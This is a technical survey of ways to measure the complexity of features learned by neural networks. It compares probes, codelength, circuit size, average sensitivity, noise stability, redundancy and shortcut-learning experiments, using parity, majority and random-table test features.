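In some networks, every hidden unit helps compute each feature. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a small network to compute the AND of every pair of inputs. In the main setting, the network had 100 input bits, of which exactly three were 1 at a time, and one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU units. A linear readout had to produce all 4,950 ANDs. A single unit can compute the AND of inputs *v*<sub>1</sub> and *v*<sub>2</sub> as ReLU(*v*<sub>1</sub> + *v*<sub>2</sub> − 1), but the network had far too few units to give each pair its own.

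After training, every hidden unit read every input, instead of the units being divided among the pairs. Each weight took one of two values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of a unit's inputs and −0.25 for the rest, in no visible pattern. For any pair of inputs, the units therefore fall into four classes, according to which weight they give each input. With a bias of 0.05, and ignoring all other inputs, their outputs are as follows.

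| Class of unit | Neither input is 1 | Only *v*<sub>1</sub> is 1 | Only *v*<sub>2</sub> is 1 | Both inputs are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: both weights positive | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B1: only the weight on *v*<sub>1</sub> positive | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B2: only the weight on *v*<sub>2</sub> positive | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C: both weights negative | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Readout: four times (A − B1 − B2 + C) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

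The last row is the AND. The other inputs add noise to each unit, but the readout averages over many units in each class, which cancels most of it. The same 1,000 units fall into different classes for each pair of inputs, so every unit contributes to all 4,950 outputs. The same design appeared even when the network had enough units to give each pair its own.

Newgas explains the preference with an approximate calculation. With *d* hidden units and *s* active inputs, the variance of the error is of order *s*<sup>2</sup>/*d* in the dense design. In an earlier theoretical design, where each unit reads only a few of the *m* inputs, it is of order *s*/(√*d* log<sup>2</sup> *m*). The dense design should therefore have the smaller error when *s* is small compared with √*d*/log<sup>2</sup> *m*. In the main experiment that ratio is only about 1.5 with natural logarithms, which is less than *s* = 3,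 so the formula does not predict the result at this size, where its missing constants matter too much. Weight decay also favours many small weights over a few large ones, which may be the more convincing explanation. With ten or more active inputs, training began to produce cruder solutions, particularly in narrow networks.

This design makes it hard to count the operations behind one feature. The count for one AND is 1,000 if we include every unit that contributes to it, about 0.2 if we divide the units equally among the outputs, and 1 if we count only what the AND would need by itself. Removing one unit at a time doesn't show which count is right, because each removal makes all the outputs slightly noisier and none of them fail. With a different readout, the same units can also supply the exclusive-or of every pair, which doubles the number of features without adding hidden units.

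Features sometimes share only some of their neurons. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained small networks on Boolean formulas and found that each computed feature had its own code, a set of neurons that all performed the same operation on the same inputs. The codes overlapped, so one neuron served several features. For some of these networks, they recovered the codes from the signs of the weights alone. The number of neurons in a feature's code is then a reasonable count of its operations, though it includes copies that exist only to reduce noise.

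The training loss can determine which kind of solution a network learns. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim in which 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. With squared error, the network computed the ReLU for half of the features and ignored the others. With errors raised to the fourth power, it computed the ReLU for all of them using overlapping codes, with 5 to 7 neurons for each feature and 10 to 12 features for each neuron. The features and the architecture were the same in both cases, so the number of neurons per feature depended partly on the loss.

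### Storing a feature and computing it

Shi and colleagues also distinguish what a network needs to store features from what it needs to compute them. If the number of features active at once has a fixed limit, the width needed to keep *d′* yes-or-no features readable grows only as log *d′*.

Computing new features takes more width than storing them. Adler and Shavit proved this in 2024, with another counting argument, for networks that can produce any chosen list of *d′* ANDs, in any order, when the weights are set accordingly. There are *d′*! possible orders, or roughly 2<sup>*d′* log *d′*</sup>, and each needs different weights. A network of width *m* with a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight has only about *m*<sup>2</sup> bits to set, so *m* must be at least of the order of √(*d′* log *d′*). Their construction comes close, with a width of order √*d′* log *d′*.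 For a million features, leaving out constants, storage takes a width of about 20 and computation about 4,500.

Shi and colleagues stress that the lower bound applies to the whole family of lists, not to any particular one. A fixed task can need a much smaller network. For the AND of every pair of *d* inputs, Hänni and colleagues constructed a layer whose width grows only as the eighth power of log *d* if each input has its own coordinate. For a million inputs, that power is about 25 billion, so the result is of theoretical interest only. Neither bound measures how much computation a single feature needs, and dividing the total width by the number of features would treat parity and a simple AND as equally complex.

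The distinction between producing a feature and preserving it matters most when the feature passes through many layers. In a ResNet, the connections that skip over each block can carry a feature from an early block to the last. A probe will detect the feature at every layer in between, even though the network computed it only once. A count of operations should include the units that produced the feature and exclude those that only preserve it.

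A feature can also be readable even though the network never learned to compute it. Hänni and colleagues showed that a linear map can read the AND of every pair of inputs from a suitable random layer, if the layer is wide enough. Newgas saw something similar after freezing the first layer at random values. Such an AND is a by-product of random weights, and later layers may never use it. Before counting the operations behind a feature, a researcher should therefore change the feature's value inside the network and check that the output responds. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did this by copying one feature's pattern of activity onto the neurons of another, and in every pair they tested, the strongest output moved to the second feature.

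## Measuring complexity without a probe

Probes, codes, layer counts and circuits all measure what it takes to compute or recover a feature. A complex feature may also change value often when the input changes slightly, be carried by few neurons, or appear late in training. Measures based on these properties don't require choosing a decoder, although most require a similar choice.

### Average sensitivity and Fourier degree

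The sensitivity of a yes-or-no feature at a given input is the number of input bits that change the feature when flipped individually. Average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all inputs. One can estimate it without any training by flipping one random bit in each of many random inputs, then multiplying the fraction of flips that change the feature by the number of input bits. With 20 bits and 10,000 trials, the standard error is at most 0.1.

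A single bit has an average sensitivity of 1. For the majority of three bits, flipping a bit changes the result only when the other two disagree, which happens half the time, so the average is 3 × 1/2 = 1.5. Flipping any of the ten bits changes their parity, so the average is 10. In the random table, flipping a bit leads to another row, whose value differs half the time, so the average is about 5.

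Fourier degree comes from writing the feature as a polynomial. If we write each 0 as 1 and each 1 as −1, for the inputs and the feature alike, then every feature *f* is a unique weighted sum of products of bits:

$$f(x)=\sum_{S}\hat f(S)\prod_{i\in S}x_i .$$

The sum runs over all sets *S* of input bits, and the Fourier degree is the size of the largest set with a nonzero coefficient. For example, the majority of three bits is (*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> + *x*<sub>3</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>3</sub>)/2, so its degree is 3.

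The two measures are closely related. Flipping bit *i* reverses the sign of every product that contains it and leaves the other products alone. The chance that the flip changes *f* works out as the sum of the squared coefficients of the products that contain *i*. Adding these chances over all the bits counts each product once for every bit in it, so

$$\text{average sensitivity}=\sum_S |S|\,\hat f(S)^2 .$$

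The squared coefficients add up to 1, so average sensitivity is the average size of the products, weighted by their squared coefficients. Fourier degree is the size of the largest product with a nonzero coefficient.

| Test feature | Average sensitivity | Fourier degree |
|---|---|---|
| One bit | 1 | 1 |
| Majority of three bits | 1.5 | 3 |
| Parity of ten bits | 10 | 10 |
| Random table on ten bits | about 5 | 10 for about 39 tables in 40 |

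Average sensitivity ranks parity as more complex than the random table, the reverse of the ranking by description length and circuit size. Parity scores ten, the highest value possible for a feature of ten bits. Average sensitivity depends only on how often the feature's value differs between neighbouring inputs, and for parity it always differs, so parity gets the maximum score even though its pattern is very simple.

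Average sensitivity also has an unexpected link with probes. Let *R²<sub>d</sub>* be the share of variance that a least-squares probe explains when it may use every product of up to *d* of the *n* input bits, as in the earlier table of nested families. For a feature that is 1 exactly half the time,

$$\text{average sensitivity}=\sum_{d=0}^{n-1}\big(1-R^2_d\big).$$

For the majority of three bits, the average sensitivity is 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5, the sum of the variances left unexplained by the best-fitting polynomials of degree 0, 1 and 2. The layer-averaged score *K* is similar, but it averages the unexplained variance over a network's layers instead of adding it up over polynomial degrees. Estimating average sensitivity doesn't require fitting a probe, but the result is the same as scoring a feature with a series of polynomial probes of increasing degree.

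Average sensitivity gives misleadingly low scores to rare features. The AND of ten bits is 1 for only one input in 1,024, so nearly all flips leave it at 0 and its average sensitivity is 0.02, although its degree is 10. Dividing by the variance of *f* corrects for this and raises the figure to 5. The maximum sensitivity over all inputs doesn't have this problem. *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions* (Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues, 2025) cites Huang's 2019 theorem that the degree is never more than the square of the maximum sensitivity. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) states that sensitivity measures are polynomially related to other standard measures, such as the depth of a decision tree. However, maximum sensitivity doesn't separate the AND of ten bits, the parity and nearly every random table, because it is 10 or close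 to 10 for all of them.

Average sensitivity, too, depends on the coordinates as well as the feature. The earlier recoding, which replaces the tenth bit with the parity of the first ten, lowers the average sensitivity of that parity from 10 to 1 and raises that of the old tenth bit from 1 to 10.

### Do trained networks favour low sensitivity?

Although sensitivity misjudges parity, it is still useful for studying networks if they tend to learn functions with low sensitivity. To test whether they do, Vasudeva and colleagues extended the measure to images and text. For an image, they add Gaussian noise to one small patch and check whether the network's prediction changes, then average over patches and images. For text, they add the noise to the vector for one token, which is a word or piece of a word.

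They compared transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, with other networks of similar training accuracy. On CIFAR-10 photographs, adding noise to a patch changed the prediction 0.5% and 0.14% of the time for two vision transformers, compared with 8% for a ResNet-18 and 37% for a DenseNet-121. A ConvMixer, which also divides images into patches but uses convolutions, had the same 8% as the ResNet, so dividing the image into patches does not explain the difference. On a task of recognising paraphrases, the rate was 0.2% for a transformer and 15% for an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network. The gap was smaller between two large pretrained image models (1.9% against 3.4%). It was also smaller when the noise covered the whole image, so the size of the effect depends on the kind of noise.

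Low sensitivity often goes together with relying on few inputs. To separate the two, Vasudeva and colleagues trained a one-layer attention model on artificial sequences in which either a few rare tokens or many common ones could predict the label. The model used whichever tokens gave the less sensitive rule. This is better evidence of a bias toward low sensitivity than the comparison of architectures, because the model could have learned either rule.

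Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, offer an explanation based on the network's weights. They move all of a transformer's weights by a tiny random step and measure the average squared change in its output. For sufficiently wide networks, as the input length *n* grows, this change is at least about the average sensitivity divided by 2*n*, however tiny the step. The parity of all *n* bits has an average sensitivity of *n*, so the bound is about one half. A transformer that computes parity on long inputs therefore stops doing so after almost any small change to its weights, and training is unlikely to find such weights or stay there. For the majority of all *n* bits, average sensitivity grows only as √*n*. For a single bit it stays at 1, and for the parity of ten fixed bits it stays at 10. In all three cases the bound shrinks to zero as *n* grows.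 Hahn and Rofin note that transformers do learn parities of a few bits well.

*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves a related result about transformers with random weights. On long enough inputs, such a network always has some input where flipping any one bit leaves the output unchanged. The paper also rejects the explanation that there are simply more functions with low sensitivity than with high. Counting supports this, because multiplying a function of *n* bits by the parity of all its bits turns an average sensitivity of *s* into *n* − *s*, so there are exactly as many functions at one end of the scale as at the other.

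But the theorem also predicts that transformers cannot learn to output the first bit, because flipping that bit changes the output for every input. The paper reports that they learn it easily at practical lengths, so results about unlimited input length are a poor guide to the difficulty of one small feature.

A preference for low sensitivity can also lead a network to the wrong function. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Zambianco and colleagues (2026) tested whether transformers trained on inputs with randomly flipped bits recover the rule that holds for clean inputs. The transformers did for a selection of sparse parities and majorities, while LSTMs failed even with modest noise. But the paper also reports that, across 3,200 random functions of a few bits, transformers tended to do worse the more the true function's average sensitivity exceeded that of the best predictor for noisy inputs.

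The Fourier expansion shows why the best prediction of a parity or majority from noisy bits is the function itself, applied to those bits. If noise leaves each bit with a correlation of *ρ* to its true value, the best prediction multiplies the coefficient of each product of *k* bits by *ρ<sup>k</sup>* and takes the sign of the sum. A parity has only one product, so shrinking its coefficient doesn't change the sign. The majority of three bits also keeps its sign for every input. A random function has products of many sizes, and the sign often changes because the coefficients of larger products shrink more.

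### Noise stability and noisy images

Most features inside a network depend on real-valued inputs, which have no bits to flip. In *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026) argue that average sensitivity extends poorly to such inputs and doesn't capture how heavily language models rely on a few tokens. Average sensitivity adds up the influence of every input, so a feature that depends strongly on five tokens can score the same as one that depends weakly on two hundred.

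Their evidence for the second objection partly reflects arithmetic rather than anything about the models. They found that in GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma-2B, only 5 to 10 of 256 tokens each had at least a tenth of the total influence, while a general theorem allows up to 1,024. In any model, at most ten tokens can each have a tenth of the total.

They propose noise stability instead, which perturbs all the inputs together:

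$$\mathrm{Stab}_\rho(f)=\mathbb E\big[f(X)\,f(Y)\big],\qquad Y=\rho X+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z,$$

where *X* and *Z* are independent Gaussian inputs. For yes-or-no inputs, the matching procedure flips each bit with probability (1 − *ρ*)/2, and the stability is Σ *ρ*<sup>|*S*|</sup> *f̂*(*S*)². If each bit flips with probability 5%, the test features change with probability 5% for one bit, 7% for the majority, 33% for the parity and 20% for the random table. The order is the same as for average sensitivity, so noise stability fixes the problem with real-valued inputs but not the one with parity.

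Fel and colleagues ran a test of this kind on individual image features. They added Gaussian noise to 2,000 validation images, at three strengths and with 100 random draws, and measured the variance of each feature's value. Features with a higher *K* varied more. Differences in scale do not explain this result. Doubling a feature's scale increases its variance under noise but, under the printed formula, lowers its *K*, so scale differences alone would make features with a higher *K* vary less. The finding suggests that *K* and sensitivity agree on natural features, even though they differ so much on parity and the random table. Natural features may include few that resemble a parity.

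### Redundancy

A network often has several units that do the same job. Chen, Zhou and Yan (2023), in *Going Beyond Neural Network Feature Similarity*, define the complexity of a layer as the largest number of its features no two of which are equivalent. Here a feature means one unit, or one channel of a convolutional layer. The definition uses category theory, but the procedure for estimating it is simple:

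1. For every pair of units in a layer, measure the squared distance between their incoming weights, and add the squared distance between their outgoing weights.
2. Merge the closest pair into one unit, adding the incoming weights and averaging the outgoing ones.
3. Repeat until the smallest distance is more than a chosen fraction *β* of the largest.

The layer's complexity is the number of units left after merging. If two ReLU units have the same weights, the merged unit has twice the input and the same outgoing weights, so it contributes the same amount as the original pair. The method uses only the weights, so it needs no data.

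Merging cut a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10 to 23% of its original parameter count, while accuracy fell only from 93.5% to 91.8%. On ImageNet, merging could remove only about 5% of the parameters in VGG networks and 10% in a ResNet50. Chen and colleagues infer that the harder task requires more complex features. In VGG networks on CIFAR-10, complexity rose over the first several layers and fell over the last several.

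The weight distance is a rough test of equivalence. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones doesn't change what the network computes, but the distance treats the rescaled unit as different from the original. The formula also leaves out the constant terms. In the ReLU network that computes parity by counting, the units ReLU(*S* − 1) and ReLU(*S* − 3) differ only in their constants, so their distance is zero even though merging them breaks the computation. The result also depends on *β*, much as an earliest readable layer depends on its threshold.

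A more basic limitation is that this procedure gives one number for a whole layer, not for each feature. Fel and colleagues nevertheless report a "strong correlation" between *K* and Chen and colleagues' measure. They don't give a coefficient or explain how they computed that measure for individual features. Their graph instead shows a redundancy score adapted from work by Nanda and colleagues. For each feature, Fel and colleagues compute the centred kernel alignment between the feature and the penultimate layer's activations, first with all the activations and then with a random 10%, 50% or 90% of them masked. The score is the average ratio of the masked value to the unmasked one. It is close to 1 if many neurons carry the feature and lower if only a few do.

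By this score, complex features were less redundant. A third comparison in the same study found no clear relationship between *K* and how many neurons a feature's dictionary direction involves. The two findings are compatible, since a direction can involve one neuron while many others correlate with it. But redundancy mainly describes how a network stores a feature. Copying the parity of ten bits onto a hundred neurons would make it highly redundant but no easier to compute.

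### Counting what activates a feature

Another method counts how many types of token activate a feature. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) used it in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* to study a small transformer trained on coded health records, in which each token stands for an event such as a high troponin result or a dose of a sedative. They trained sparse autoencoders with 3,072 features at ten points in the network and counted the token types for each feature.

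| Measure | Layer 0 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average token types per feature | 2.9 | 29.9 |
| Features that respond to one token type | 45.7% | 0.5% |
| Features confined to one clinical category | 85.3% | 4.4% |

Sainsbury and colleagues describe this as a tenfold increase in feature complexity. The autoencoder allows 16 active features per token at every layer, so features in deeper layers are not more active overall, but they respond to more types of token. Still, 92% of the features at layer 6 drew more than half of their activations from a single clinical category, such as laboratory tests or medication.

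How broadly a feature activates does not measure how complex it is. A feature that responds to every laboratory test is broad, but the network can compute it by looking up the token in a list. A feature that responds to a high troponin result only if an earlier one was normal is narrow, but the network must combine two distant events to compute it. The four test features also differ in complexity, although they are about equally broad, since each is 1 for about half of the inputs.

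The increase with depth is plausibly connected to computation. Layer 0 has not yet combined information from different tokens, so its features mostly identify the current token. A deeper feature can respond to the patient's history and stay active whatever the next token is, which makes it broad. Breadth may therefore indicate that a feature depends on context, but a direct test would hold the token fixed and change what came before it. A count of token types also rises whenever a feature responds weakly to one more rare token. These weak responses have less effect on the entropy of a feature's activations over clinical categories, which rose from 0.06 to 0.43 nats.

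These counts describe whole layers better than single features. Only 21% of the features reappeared when Sainsbury and colleagues trained the autoencoder with other random seeds, and they advise treating individual features as illustrations.

### When a feature appears in training

Fel and colleagues' time-to-decode score measures how late in training a feature becomes readable. Let *f*<sub>*n*</sub><sup>(*i*)</sup>(*x*) be the penultimate layer's representation after epoch *i* out of *e* epochs, and let *z* be a feature of the finished network. Then

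$$\Lambda(x,z)=1-\frac1e\sum_{i=1}^{e} I_{\mathcal V}\big(f_n^{(i)}(x)\to z\big).$$

This measure is defined like *K*, but over training epochs instead of layers. It still uses linear probes, but it measures when the feature appears during training rather than how deep in the network it lies.

Λ and *K* have a correlation of nearly 0.5, so a linear fit on one score explains about a quarter of the variance in the other. Some of this overlap may come from differences in scale, because a feature with a small variance scores high on both unless one rescales it first. Λ also depends on the training schedule, since a lower learning rate can delay every feature.

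The measure used can also affect when a feature seems to appear. Vasudeva and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. Its accuracy on new sums stayed low until about epoch 9,800, long after it had learned the training examples. But its sensitivity to noise fell steadily from epoch 3,000, a change that accuracy alone would miss.

### Which of two features a network prefers

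Some features can be decoded from a network before it is trained. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made images of objects with ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, so that they could control exactly which features predicted the label. They first trained linear probes on the upper layers of untrained AlexNet and ResNet-50 networks. In both, colour was the easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture. A probe on AlexNet's last convolutional layer decoded colour perfectly.

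They then trained networks on images in which two features predicted the label equally well. When colour and shape were both perfect predictors, colour was much easier to decode from the trained network than shape. When shape and texture were both perfect predictors, shape was easier to decode. In AlexNet, the less decodable feature was sometimes harder to decode after training than before, even though it was enough to solve the task. In both comparisons, the feature that was easier to decode after training had also been easier to decode linearly before it.

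In another experiment, the easier feature could be less predictive than the harder one. The input had 32 bits. The easy feature was a linear function of the first sixteen, and the hard feature required an exclusive-or on the other sixteen. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, while the easy one matched it between 50% and 100% of the time, depending on the data set. Hermann and Lampinen report cases in which the network suppressed a more predictive feature in favour of an easier, less predictive one. A measure of complexity that predicts such shortcuts would be useful in practice, and readability in the untrained network takes little compute to check.

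The evidence for the image features rests on only two pairs of features, though, and a measure with no predictive value would get both pairs right by chance one time in four. The agreement between AlexNet and ResNet-50 adds some support, but both are convolutional networks trained on the same images.

### Why gradient descent struggles with parity

If a feature's complexity is the time it takes to learn, parity is easy for one learner and hard for another. Gaussian elimination finds the parity of ten unknown bits among twenty from about two dozen examples. Gradient descent has the same labels but uses them differently. Suppose a network *N* learns labels *f(x)* of 1 or −1 by minimising the squared error. The gradient for one weight *w* is

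$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\,\mathbb E\big[(N-f)^2\big]=2\,\mathbb E\Big[N\,\frac{\partial N}{\partial w}\Big]-2\,\mathbb E\Big[f\,\frac{\partial N}{\partial w}\Big].$$

Only the last term depends on the labels. If *f* is a parity, this term is proportional to the Fourier coefficient of ∂*N*/∂*w* for the same set of bits. Parities of different sets are uncorrelated, so the squared coefficients over all sets add up to the mean square of ∂*N*/∂*w*. There are 184,756 sets of ten bits, so their average squared coefficient is at most 1/184,756 of that total. For a typical set, the label-dependent term is therefore at most about 1/430 of the size of ∂*N*/∂*w*. A batch would need roughly 185,000 examples for this term to be as large as the sampling noise.

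Gaussian elimination avoids this because it uses each example as an exact equation. A gradient averages over examples, which cancels out nearly all the information about which bits matter.

The difficulty grows with the number of possible sets. For the parity of two bits among twenty, there are only 190 sets, so the useful part can be about 1/14 of the size of ∂*N*/∂*w*, which is consistent with the success of transformers on sparse parities. For fifty bits among a hundred, there are about 10<sup>29</sup> sets, and no realistic batch is large enough. The argument applies only on average over sets, so a network whose starting weights happen to favour the right set could still learn it quickly.

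The network can begin to improve much sooner on the random table than on parity, because each bit's slight correlation with the answer, about 1/32, becomes detectable after roughly a thousand examples. Learning the whole table still requires seeing most of its rows. Vasudeva and colleagues prove a weak version of this pattern for transformers with a simplified form of attention, in a limit where training behaves like a kernel method. These networks learn products of fewer bits at least as fast as longer products, provided both products have an even number of bits or both have an odd number. Average sensitivity ranks parity above the random table because all of parity's weight lies on one long product, which also leaves gradient descent with almost no signal.

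## Comparing the measures and choosing one

The rules behind the four test features are known, so comparing their scores shows where the measures disagree. A higher number means an easier feature in the first three rows of the table and a more complex one in the other rows.

| Measure | One bit | Majority of three bits | Parity of ten bits | Random table on ten bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | about 1 bit |
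| V-information, logistic probe | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | about 0.01 bit |
| *R²*, least-squares probe | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | about 0.01 |
| Examples for 95% accuracy, Gaussian elimination | 23 | never | 23 | never |
| Examples for 95% accuracy, lookup table on ten known bits | about 2,360 | about 2,360 | about 2,360 | about 2,360 |
| Codelength, separate code for each type of rule | 4.3 bits | 10.2 bits | 17.5 bits | 1,041.5 bits |
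| Epiplexity, 500 labels | 4 bits | 10 bits | 18 bits | about 0 bits |
| Epiplexity, 5,000 labels | 4 bits | 10 bits | 18 bits | 1,042 bits |
| Hidden layers, unlimited width | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden layers, one unit per layer | 0 | 0 | at most 3 | at least 9 for nearly all |
| Two-input gates | 0 | 4 | 9 | at least 105 for nearly all |
| Threshold gates, at most one hidden layer | 0 | 1 | at most 11 | 12 to about 513 for nearly all |
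| Average sensitivity | 1 | 1.5 | 10 | about 5 |
| Chance of changing if each bit flips with probability 5% | 5% | 7% | 33% | 20% |
| Fourier degree | 1 | 3 | 10 | 10 for about 39 in 40 |

The table has no rows for the layer-averaged score *K*, prediction depth, redundancy, time-to-decode or the entropy of nonlinearity, because these measures describe a trained network. A rule on twenty bits has no such score until some network computes the rule.

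### Why the rankings differ

No measure in the table ranks the majority as easier than the single bit, so the measures differ mostly on parity and the random table.

Two features tie when a measure leaves out the resource that separates them. Mutual information leaves out all computation, so all four features tie. They also tie under a lookup-table learner, because it never uses a rule. V-information with a logistic probe does not count the threshold at the probe's output, so the majority ties with the single bit, but the two differ under a least-squares probe. If width is unlimited, one hidden layer has room for every row of the random table, so the table and parity tie on layer count. They usually tie on Fourier degree too, because it depends only on the largest product in a feature, and parity and most random tables contain the product of all ten bits.

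Gaussian elimination gives the oddest order. Parity and the single bit are equally easy, and the majority is harder, because the algorithm can learn only parities. Any measure built on one learning algorithm will rate the features that suit that algorithm as simpler.

The reversals have a simpler pattern, which depends on what each measure counts. Codelength, gate counts and the layer count with one unit per layer all score the random table far above parity because they count the parts of a rule, and the table has 1,024 independent entries. Average sensitivity and noise rank parity highest because they count changes between neighbouring inputs, and parity changes between every pair of neighbours. Epiplexity with 500 labels ranks the random table below even the single bit, since storing the table would take more bits than it saves.

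Codelength and gate counts are better measures of how much memory or circuitry a feature requires. *R²* and average sensitivity better predict whether a linear readout will recover the feature, or whether gradient descent will get an early signal from it.

### What each score describes

The measures also differ in what a score belongs to, and mixing this up is an easy way to misuse one.

| Measure | Held fixed | Counted | Score belongs to | Typical failure |
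|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-averaged V-information, *K* | Linear probe, network | Unexplained variance, averaged over layers | A feature in one network | Hides how readability changes with depth |
| Accuracy at a fixed budget | Probe, training algorithm, number of examples | Correct predictions | A feature at one layer | The ranking changes with the budget |
| *ε* sample complexity | Probe, training algorithm, tolerance | Examples | A feature at one layer | No finite value if the loss stays above the tolerance |
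| Online codelength | Probe, training algorithm, number of labels | Bits needed to send the labels | A feature at one layer, for one data set | Grows with the number of labels |
| Surplus description length | Probe, training algorithm, tolerance | Bits of loss above the tolerance | A feature at one layer | Infinite if the tolerance is out of reach |
| Epiplexity | Time limit, amount of data | Bits in the best program | A data set, or one feature's labels | Low for trivial and unlearnable features alike |
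| Earliest readable layer | Probe, threshold | Layers | A feature in one network | The ranking changes with the threshold |
| Prediction depth | Nearest-neighbour probe, network | Layers until the answer settles | One input | Unusual training can delay the answer |
| Complexity order | Width and training of the imitators | Nonlinear layers | Components of one layer | Poorly trained imitators inflate it |
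| Circuit size | Permitted gates | Gates | A function | Usually only an upper bound is known |
| Entropy of nonlinearity | Network, data | Bits in the pattern of switches | A layer | Changes with how the network computes the same function |
| Merging of similar units | Distance threshold | Units left after merging | A layer | Treats a rescaled copy as a different unit |
| Average sensitivity | Input coordinates | Flips that change the feature | A function | Gives parity the maximum score |
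| Time-to-decode | Linear probe, training schedule | Unexplained variance, averaged over epochs | A feature in one training run | A lower learning rate can delay every feature |

A score for a layer cannot be used to rank the features inside it. Scores for a function, such as its circuit size or average sensitivity on the raw input, are the same for a trained network and an untrained one, so they cannot be used to identify what training made easier.

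### Does codelength predict shortcuts?

One test of a complexity measure is whether it matches a known rule. A harder test is whether its scores predict something that wasn't used to compute them, most obviously a network's reliance on shortcuts.

A language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another may accept that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", because both sentences contain the same words. Yet a probe can recover who did what to whom from BERT with over 90% accuracy. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) proposed that the model uses word overlap because that feature is easier to extract.

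Each of their tasks has a target feature, which determines the label, and a spurious feature, which usually accompanies it. Training starts with examples that have both features or neither, so either feature predicts the label perfectly. The researchers then replace a share of these with examples that have only the spurious feature, which give the model evidence against relying on that feature. They measure relative extractability as the online codelength of the spurious feature divided by that of the target. A high ratio means that the target is comparatively easy to extract.

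They built 20 pairs of features from three points of English grammar, such as whether a verb agrees with its subject, and fine-tuned five models on 2,000 sentences per task. For each pair, they found the smallest share of spurious-only examples at which the model classified almost perfectly (F-score above 0.99). The table gives the rank correlation between that share and each of three possible predictors.

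| Model | Ratio of codelengths | Spurious feature alone | Target feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.71 | 0.44 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.73 | 0.14 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.27 | 0.48 |
| Recurrent network on GloVe word vectors | −0.58 | −0.49 | 0.36 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.45 | −0.08 |

The easier the target feature was relative to the spurious one, the less evidence the models needed to use it. When the target was much easier, they used it even if nothing in the training data favored it. For RoBERTa and GPT-2, though, the ratio predicted little better than the spurious feature's codelength alone.

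This is the best evidence that a complexity score predicts behaviour, but the score is not fully independent of the behaviour. Lovering and colleagues did not freeze the network when they measured codelength, so their score reflects how fast the whole model learns a feature during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also produced the behaviour they wanted to predict. For the English sentences, they estimated the target feature's codelength by training a classifier to separate examples with only the spurious feature from examples with both features, which the model also has to learn to do in the main task. They say that they have not established causation.

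Lovering and colleagues' artificial task shows a practical problem with the score. A small recurrent network read sequences of ten numbers, and the spurious feature was whether the sequence contained a 2. When the target was whether the sequence contained a 1, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the examples contradicted the spurious feature. When the target was whether the first and last numbers matched, the network failed to learn the right rule even when a large share of the examples did. The codelengths of these two targets were 0.29 and 398 kilobits. But the data set had 200,000 labels, which a uniform code can send in 200 kilobits without any classifier. Lovering and colleagues attribute the excess to classifiers that overfitted the early blocks. A longer codelength may therefore mean only that the early classifiers were more confidently wrong, once codelengths exceed that of the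 uniform code.

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, repeated the test with reinforcement learning. GPT-2 continued film reviews and earned a reward for positive text when the target feature was present and for negative text when it was absent. When the training data contained no evidence against the spurious feature, the reward on prompts with only one of the two features rose with the codelength ratio. In three tasks with progressively harder targets, prompts with only the spurious feature had to make up 1%, 5% and 50% of the training data before the model earned a high reward on such prompts. Adding more of them often did not improve the reward on prompts with only the target feature. Cruz and colleagues calculated their correlations only from runs in which training converged.

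It matters whether a feature is measured before or after the model learns the task. Lovering and colleagues scored each model before. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) used codelength on models already trained to avoid certain biases, including reliance on overlapping words. Debiasing made the bias easier to extract. A short codelength after training can therefore belong to a feature that the model has learned not to use.

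### Features that predict equally well

A network may prefer a feature because it is easy to extract or because it predicts the label well. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates these two properties using generated data in which each can be set independently. Each input contains two hidden numbers, one for a core feature and one for a shortcut. A feature's predictivity is how often the sign of its number matches the class. Multiplying that number by a larger factor before adding it to a 100-dimensional input makes the feature more available, meaning easier to extract.

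If the two features are correlated, even an optimal classifier should rely somewhat on the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues therefore define shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the optimal classifier's, on a scale from −1 to 1. The core feature always had a predictivity of 90%. When the shortcut was equally predictive, networks preferred whichever feature was more available. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they preferred it even if it was less predictive, and in one example the bias reached 0.53. Linear networks showed relatively little bias, but a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce it, and deeper networks had more.

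They also derive the trade-off for very wide networks with one hidden layer. Let *a* be a feature's amplification and *μ* the distance of its class means from zero, which grows with predictivity. A linear network is equally sensitive to both features whatever their amplification, while a ReLU network is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 when

$$a_1\mu_1 > a_2\mu_2 .$$

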